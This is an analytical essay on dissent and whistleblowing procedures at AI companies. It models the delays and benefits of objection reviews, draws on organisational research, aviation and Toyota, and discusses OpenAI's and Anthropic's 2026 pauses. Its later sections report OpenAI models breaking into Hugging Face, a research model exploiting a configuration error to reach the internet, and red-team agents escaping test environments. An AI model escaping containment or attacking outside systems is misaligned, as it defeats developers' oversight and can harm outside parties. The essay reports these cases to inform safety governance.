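Evidence about AI companies' channels comes mainly from a few conversations. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* says interviews with current and former insiders showed that many employees don't know about their company's reporting system, don't understand it or don't trust it. One insider said that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. NRC staff who complained about ratings and missed opportunities describe similar consequences.

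AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed. It supports whistleblowers, so the people who talk to it are probably more worried than their colleagues. It also acknowledges that some companies' systems may be working relatively well, and its impression of at least one was "okay". Since the interviews, OpenAI has rewritten its policy and Anthropic has published one, so some employees may now know more about their options.

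Even a random sample of the likely size would give only a rough estimate. If AIWI had chosen ten employees at random and seven had distrusted their channel, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A random sample of 400 would narrow the range to about five percentage points either way. A company could run such a survey in a week, though staff would have to believe it was anonymous.

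### Figures that would settle the question

A count of reports means little on its own, because it leaves out people who had concerns but didn't report them. Thirty reports would be reassuring if ten other people had stayed silent, but not if 300 had. To interpret the count, companies would need to separate reports of misconduct from disagreements about risk, then ask in an anonymous survey how many people had kept a serious safety concern to themselves.

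Companies could also publish the share of concerns that reviewers upheld and the share that changed a decision. Outside experts could re-examine a random sample of rejected concerns to check whether reviewers were dismissing sound objections. A company should report how long each case took to close and how many concerns it answered before the training run or release went ahead.

The later careers of people who raise concerns would be the best evidence about retaliation, because they would capture the subtle consequences that insiders fear and that seldom reach court. A company could compare them with colleagues of similar rank, team and past performance, and check two years later who had been promoted, lost responsibilities or left. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who raise concerns may already be unhappier than their colleagues and more likely to leave, whatever the company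 does.

The main practical obstacle is the small number of people involved. Suppose that 40 people at one company raised concerns and eight of them (20%) left within two years, compared with 12% of similar colleagues. At the colleagues' rate, about five of the 40 would be expected to leave, and eight or more would leave by chance about 10% of the time. Publishing details about so few people could also identify them, which the NRC gave as its reason for censoring its survey.

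Companies could solve both problems by giving their records to an independent body that published only combined results. If 200 people at several companies had raised concerns and 40 had left, the rate would still be 20%, but chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in 1,000.

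## How much dissent procedures slow decisions

A manager can accept that some warnings are right and still oppose a dissent procedure because it would slow the company down. The delay depends on how many decisions employees object to, how long each review takes, and whether the company has to wait for the review to end before acting. AI companies publish almost none of the data needed to calculate this delay, so the example below uses invented numbers.

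### The price of a ten-day review

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 launches have a serious flaw, which makes 50 flawed launches and 950 sound ones. Staff object to 60% of the flawed launches (30) and to 10% of the sound ones (95). If someone has objected to a launch, the chance that it is flawed is

30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 24%

A launch that draws an objection is about ten times as likely to be flawed as one that doesn't. About a quarter of the launches that draw objections are flawed, compared with 20 of the other 875, or about 2%. A manager could still come to see the objectors as people who are usually wrong, because about three in four objections are false alarms.

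Now suppose that every objection leads to a review, which delays the launch by ten days and averts 80% of the harm if there is a flaw. Let H be the harm from a flawed launch, expressed as the number of days' delay that would cost the same. The review pays when

0.24 × 0.80 × H > 10

so H has to exceed about 52 days. If the company reviewed every launch, whether or not anyone had objected, H would have to exceed 250 days, because only 5% of launches have a flaw. Much of the value of an objection is that it tells reviewers where to look.

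The result also depends on whose harm counts. If a flaw would do the company as much harm as a 30-day delay, and do the public harm equivalent to another 300 days, the review isn't worth the delay for the company alone but is well worth it when the public's harm is included.

The 125 reviews take 1,250 days, or an average of 1.25 days per launch. A company that made 40 such decisions a year, each waiting for the one before, would lose 50 days. But real objections may be much rarer. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission file about 18 formal dissents a year, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Even if each dissent held up a decision for 100 days, the average delay would be less than a day, though staff might file more dissents if they were less afraid.

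Objections delay a release less when people raise them early. The engineer who doubts the cyberattack tests has a week before the release, so a ten-day review that starts at once delays it by three days and is worthwhile if H exceeds about 16 days. An objection made ten days before the release would cause no delay. People who wait until they are certain, or until they have found the courage, increase the delay needed to act on their warnings.

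### When people stop objecting

| Situation | Objections per 1,000 launches | Chance that an objection is right | Flaws nobody reports | Average delay per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 125 | 24% | 20 | 1.25 days |
| Fear cuts all objections to a third | About 42 | 24% | 40 | 0.4 days |
| Staff object to half of all sound launches | 505 | 6% | 20 | 5 days |

If fear suppresses sound and unsound objections equally, the number of missed flaws doubles, but the objections people still make are right as often as before. A manager looking back over them would see no sign of trouble and would notice that launches were faster. The company would save about 830 days of review, but if H were 500 days, it would also suffer harm equivalent to 8,000 days, which the reviews would have prevented.

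The last row shows the case managers worry about, in which people object freely to sound launches. The average delay rises to five days, and a review is worthwhile only when H exceeds about 210 days. A company can respond by asking for reasons and evidence, which weak objections will often lack. Making people afraid to object would also shorten the queue, but it would remove good warnings along with bad ones.

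A second objection can add a lot of information. Suppose another employee examines the launch independently and is just as accurate as the first. Both would object to 36% of the flawed launches (18) and 1% of the sound ones (9.5 on average), so when both object, the chance of a flaw rises to about 65%. A ten-day review is then worth the delay if H exceeds about 19 days. But if the second person trusts the first and repeats the objection, the chance stays at 24%, even if 100 people do the same.

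Most real cases lie between these two, since colleagues see many of the same test results and talk to each other. Reviewers should ask each objector what they saw and whether they had already heard someone else's view. Two people who found different problems with the same tests may provide much stronger evidence than a long list of people who are all relying on a single observation.

### Disagreement at fast and slow companies

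A company that argues more might decide just as quickly, although the example assumes that an objection always takes time. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms with between 50 and 500 employees in 1984 and 1985, when their technology and competitors were changing quickly. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each firm's top management team and traced one or two major decisions from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act.

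Four of the firms took six weeks to four months over these decisions, and the other four took six to 18 months. Eisenhardt found no pattern linking speed to the amount of conflict, either in the team generally or over the decision itself. Autocratic chief executives were not consistently faster either. The fast teams considered more options at once, paid closer attention to current information about the business, and had a way to end arguments.

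A vice president at one of the fast firms called its method "consensus with qualification". Everyone on the team first tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive heard all the views and then decided, often together with the most relevant vice president. At a firm that Eisenhardt calls Forefront, executives disagreed about whether a new product would take engineers away from a more innovative one. They argued over several meetings until the chief executive chose, and not everyone agreed with the choice. Andy Grove recommended a similar procedure.

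The slow teams let disagreements drag on. One, which Eisenhardt calls Presidential, argued for a year about whether to develop a product with an American partner and decided only after several opponents had left the firm. An executive there said that working by consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power". At another firm, Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one option for most of a year, and the whole team opposed it when he finally presented it. As a deadline approached, he chose a different product without consulting anyone. Hearing the objections earlier would probably have saved him months.

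Suppressing open argument may also lead people to seek influence covertly. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, also studied eight microcomputer firms. They traced office politics, meaning often covert attempts to influence decisions, to the concentration of power. Autocratic chief executives engaged in politics and encouraged it among their subordinates. In the 1989 paper, Eisenhardt adds that politics seemed to slow decisions.

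Eisenhardt drew the explanations in her 1989 study from the same eight firms she used to illustrate them, so she was proposing a theory more than testing one. She also cites earlier research that found the opposite, including a study of 25 major decisions in which disagreements caused interruptions and delays. Her subjects were senior executives arguing about products, who risked less by disagreeing than a junior engineer does by questioning a release. The fast firms performed better, but she calls that evidence tenuous because so much else affects performance.

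Still, by Eisenhardt's averages, the slow firms took about 11 months longer to decide than the fast ones, which is much more time than any reasonable review would add. A company that spends ten days examining an objection and then decides could easily be quicker than one that allows no formal objections and lets the argument continue for months. Her results favour a procedure with a clear end and count against requiring everyone to agree.

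### Stopping a production line and challenging a captain

Toyota lets almost any worker send a signal that can stop production, but production doesn't stop very often. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord that runs alongside the assembly line (some plants now use buttons). A light and a sound call the team leader, who comes to help while the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area. If they can fix the problem by then, the leader cancels the signal and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they have dealt with it.

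The cord separates asking for attention from stopping work. A company could handle objections to launches similarly, with a quick check first and a full review only for those that survive it. Suppose that in the original example a one-day check clears 80% of the objections to sound launches, and also wrongly clears 10% of the objections to flawed ones. Of the 125 objections, 46 go on to the ten-day review. The total delay is

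(125 × 1) + (46 × 10) = 585 days

which is less than half of the original 1,250. The company still examines 27 of the 30 flawed launches to which someone objected.

Toyota's workers pull the cord routinely, so doing it doesn't take much courage. A channel that receives three objections a year can't become routine. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a team leader can usually see a badly fitted part, while a day may not be long enough to tell whether old cyberattack tests still apply.

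Airlines faced a more urgent version of the problem. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear fault. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators found that the captain had not responded properly to his crew's remarks about fuel, and that the crew had not made clear how serious the shortage was. United and other airlines then began training crews to share information and challenge the captain, an approach now known as crew resource management.

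Part of the training teaches junior pilots short scripts for what to say and when to become more insistent. One version, PACE, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. In a meeting, the engineer could first ask whether anyone has repeated the cyberattack tests since the model's last round of training (probe). If the answer is vague, the engineer could say that the old results may be misleading (alert), and then that the team should not release the model until it has new ones (challenge). The emergency step, which in a cockpit can mean taking over the controls, has no equivalent for the engineer unless the company provides one.

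The steps take a minute or two and make it harder for others to mistake an objection for a passing remark, as happened before Challenger's launch. A script also makes speaking up less risky for the speaker, because everyone recognises the words as part of the job. It is hard to say how many accidents these scripts have prevented, since flying has become safer for many other reasons. A captain, being on the aircraft, also has a strong motive to listen that a product manager lacks.

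### Four designs

Scripts help people state an objection clearly, but the company still has to decide how much power the objection has. Four common designs differ in how long they delay a decision and how well they protect against a bad one.

| Design | Delay | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | None required | Only as good as the leaders' willingness to take the advice | Leaders can reject it |
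| Written dissent attached to the decision | A few hours | The people deciding know about the objection | It stops nothing |
| Time-limited review | Up to the limit | Someone else examines the evidence | Some questions take longer than the limit |
| Power to halt | Until someone lifts the halt | Nothing irreversible happens during the check | False alarms and misuse |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows the first design, since the company's leaders can reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends. This design is fast and keeps responsibility clear, but it would not have helped the Challenger engineers, whose advice managers heard and rejected.

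Attaching a written dissent takes little more time. Anthropic does something similar with its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff comment on weaknesses in a draft, and the comments go with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide. The company then sends the decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors can see an objection that the executives rejected, although only after the decision. Dissenters should be able to write their own statements, because a summary by someone else could weaken the objection.

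A time limit makes a review predictable, but the company has to choose its length. In the original example, a three-day review that averts 50% of the harm justifies the delay when H exceeds 25 days. The extra seven days of a full review avert another 30%, so they are justified only when H exceeds about 97 days. The company also has to decide what happens if the reviewers run out of time. If the launch then goes ahead by default, managers can get their way by supplying information slowly. If it stays on hold, the objector can prolong the delay by raising questions that nobody can answer quickly.

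OpenAI already has a procedure for halting work, but it applies to warnings from software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is on those who want to continue, as it normally was at NASA before a launch. Neither procedure in OpenAI's policy on raising concerns requires a pause when the warning comes from an employee.

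For a release that the company can reverse, a written dissent and a review that runs alongside the release will usually be enough. Suppose the harm from a flawed model builds up evenly over 100 days and stops when the company withdraws it. A ten-day review that starts on the day of release would miss only the first 10% of the harm. Waiting for the review would avert that part as well, but this would justify a ten-day delay only if

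0.24 × 0.80 × 0.10 × H > 10

or H exceeds about 520 days. This assumes that the company really would withdraw the model. A manager who has announced a product to customers may demand stronger evidence to take it back than to postpone it.

When the harm could be immediate and permanent, the same review helps only if it happens before the company acts, and the threshold falls back to about 52 days. This is the argument for a power to halt some training runs and internal deployments. Although engineers can stop a training run and later resume it from a saved copy, a model that can use software tools may do damage outside the company while it is still in training or testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. A model that staff use for research can alter the company's code, and the change may go unnoticed for months.

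Giving every employee an unlimited power to halt work would invite the abuse that managers fear. It would be safer to let a qualified employee, such as a member of the team that tests the model, stop a risky activity for perhaps three days by giving reasons in writing. The head of the project could not lift the halt alone, and it would end after that period unless a panel extended it. At most, a mistaken halt would leave expensive computers idle for three days, unless the company gave them other work.

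### Shorter tests and longer pauses

How much time a dissent procedure adds depends partly on how long the company already spends on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testing sometimes lasted less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said its tests had become more efficient, which is possible because software can now run many tests that people once ran by hand.

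A ten-day review would add about 5% to six months of testing but would more than double a one-week test period. The same review therefore looks like a much bigger obstacle at a company that has shortened its testing.

Less testing can also make objections less accurate. If staff have so little time that they object to only 30% of flawed launches instead of 60%, the number of unreported flaws in the original example rises from 20 to 35, and the chance that an objection is right falls from 24% to about 14%. Managers might then decide that dissenters had become less reliable, even though the company had taken away the time they needed to find good evidence.

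In 2026 the companies also stopped some work for much longer than a typical review would take.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
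| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The main training of a new model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest training run restarted.

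The framework requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A rule OpenAI had written in advance therefore required at least some of the delay.

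The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training without live internet access. Real problems were therefore found during the pause, whoever or whatever prompted it.

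None of this measures how much dissent slows decisions, because security incidents and the framework would have been reason enough for OpenAI's pauses, whatever its staff thought. The pauses are better evidence of how much delay a problem can cause once it has led to an incident. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, 2.5 times the length of one review in the example.

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run, and says that its new security standards have caused great cost and delay. A company that accepts this for the sake of security could probably also accept a delay of a few days to examine an engineer's objection.

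### The argument from competition

A company may reply that even a few days' delay is too long if its rivals keep going. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the steps Anthropic would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to take the recommended steps if other companies didn't.

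Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all the companies together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In version 3.1, which took effect in April, Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model under two conditions. If it had a significant lead, it would delay until it believed the lead was gone. If it had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures, it would delay until its own were at least as good. It also said it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

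Others made the same point about OpenAI's pause in August. In *OpenAI、自らAI開発を減速 「安全より競争」を止められるか*, an article for a Japanese technology site, Raymond (2026) warned that if one company slowed down, other companies or countries might speed up, and competitive pressure could then make everyone accelerate again. He thought much depended on whether competitors worldwide, including those in China, would also slow down.

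The argument has some merit even for short delays. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will soon release a model that does the same harm anyway. Reviewing the company's own model then averts only half as much harm on average, so H has to exceed about 104 days instead of 52. Competition can also increase the loss from each day of delay, which raises the required H further.

Competition is a better argument for releasing a model that resembles those already available than for continuing a dangerous training run. If attackers can choose between similar models from several companies, holding one back may achieve little. But if a model might escape from its developer's control during training, a rival's launch does not reduce that risk, and the review is as useful as it would be without competition.

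A company with a two-week lead might lose it by pausing for six weeks, but an average delay of 1.25 days would rarely change who is ahead, especially if staff raise objections early enough for reviewers to examine them while other work continues. Even if a company is right to drop a promise to pause indefinitely, it may still have time for a three-day review. A company could also lose its lead after a serious accident, and outsiders could become less willing to trust it with the next model.

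The claim that a rival will go ahead anyway is also easy to make and hard to check, and each company can cite the others. Anthropic acknowledged in April that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It also added a rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with the risks from other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. An employee who thinks executives are exaggerating the threat from rivals would at least have a second group to persuade.

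Long pauses are harder to defend than short ones, because a company that stops for months may fall behind. The staff who signed the July letter therefore asked for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together. Even with such tools, a single company would still need to be able to halt on its own, because an engineer who sees a model escaping from its test environment can't wait for an international agreement.
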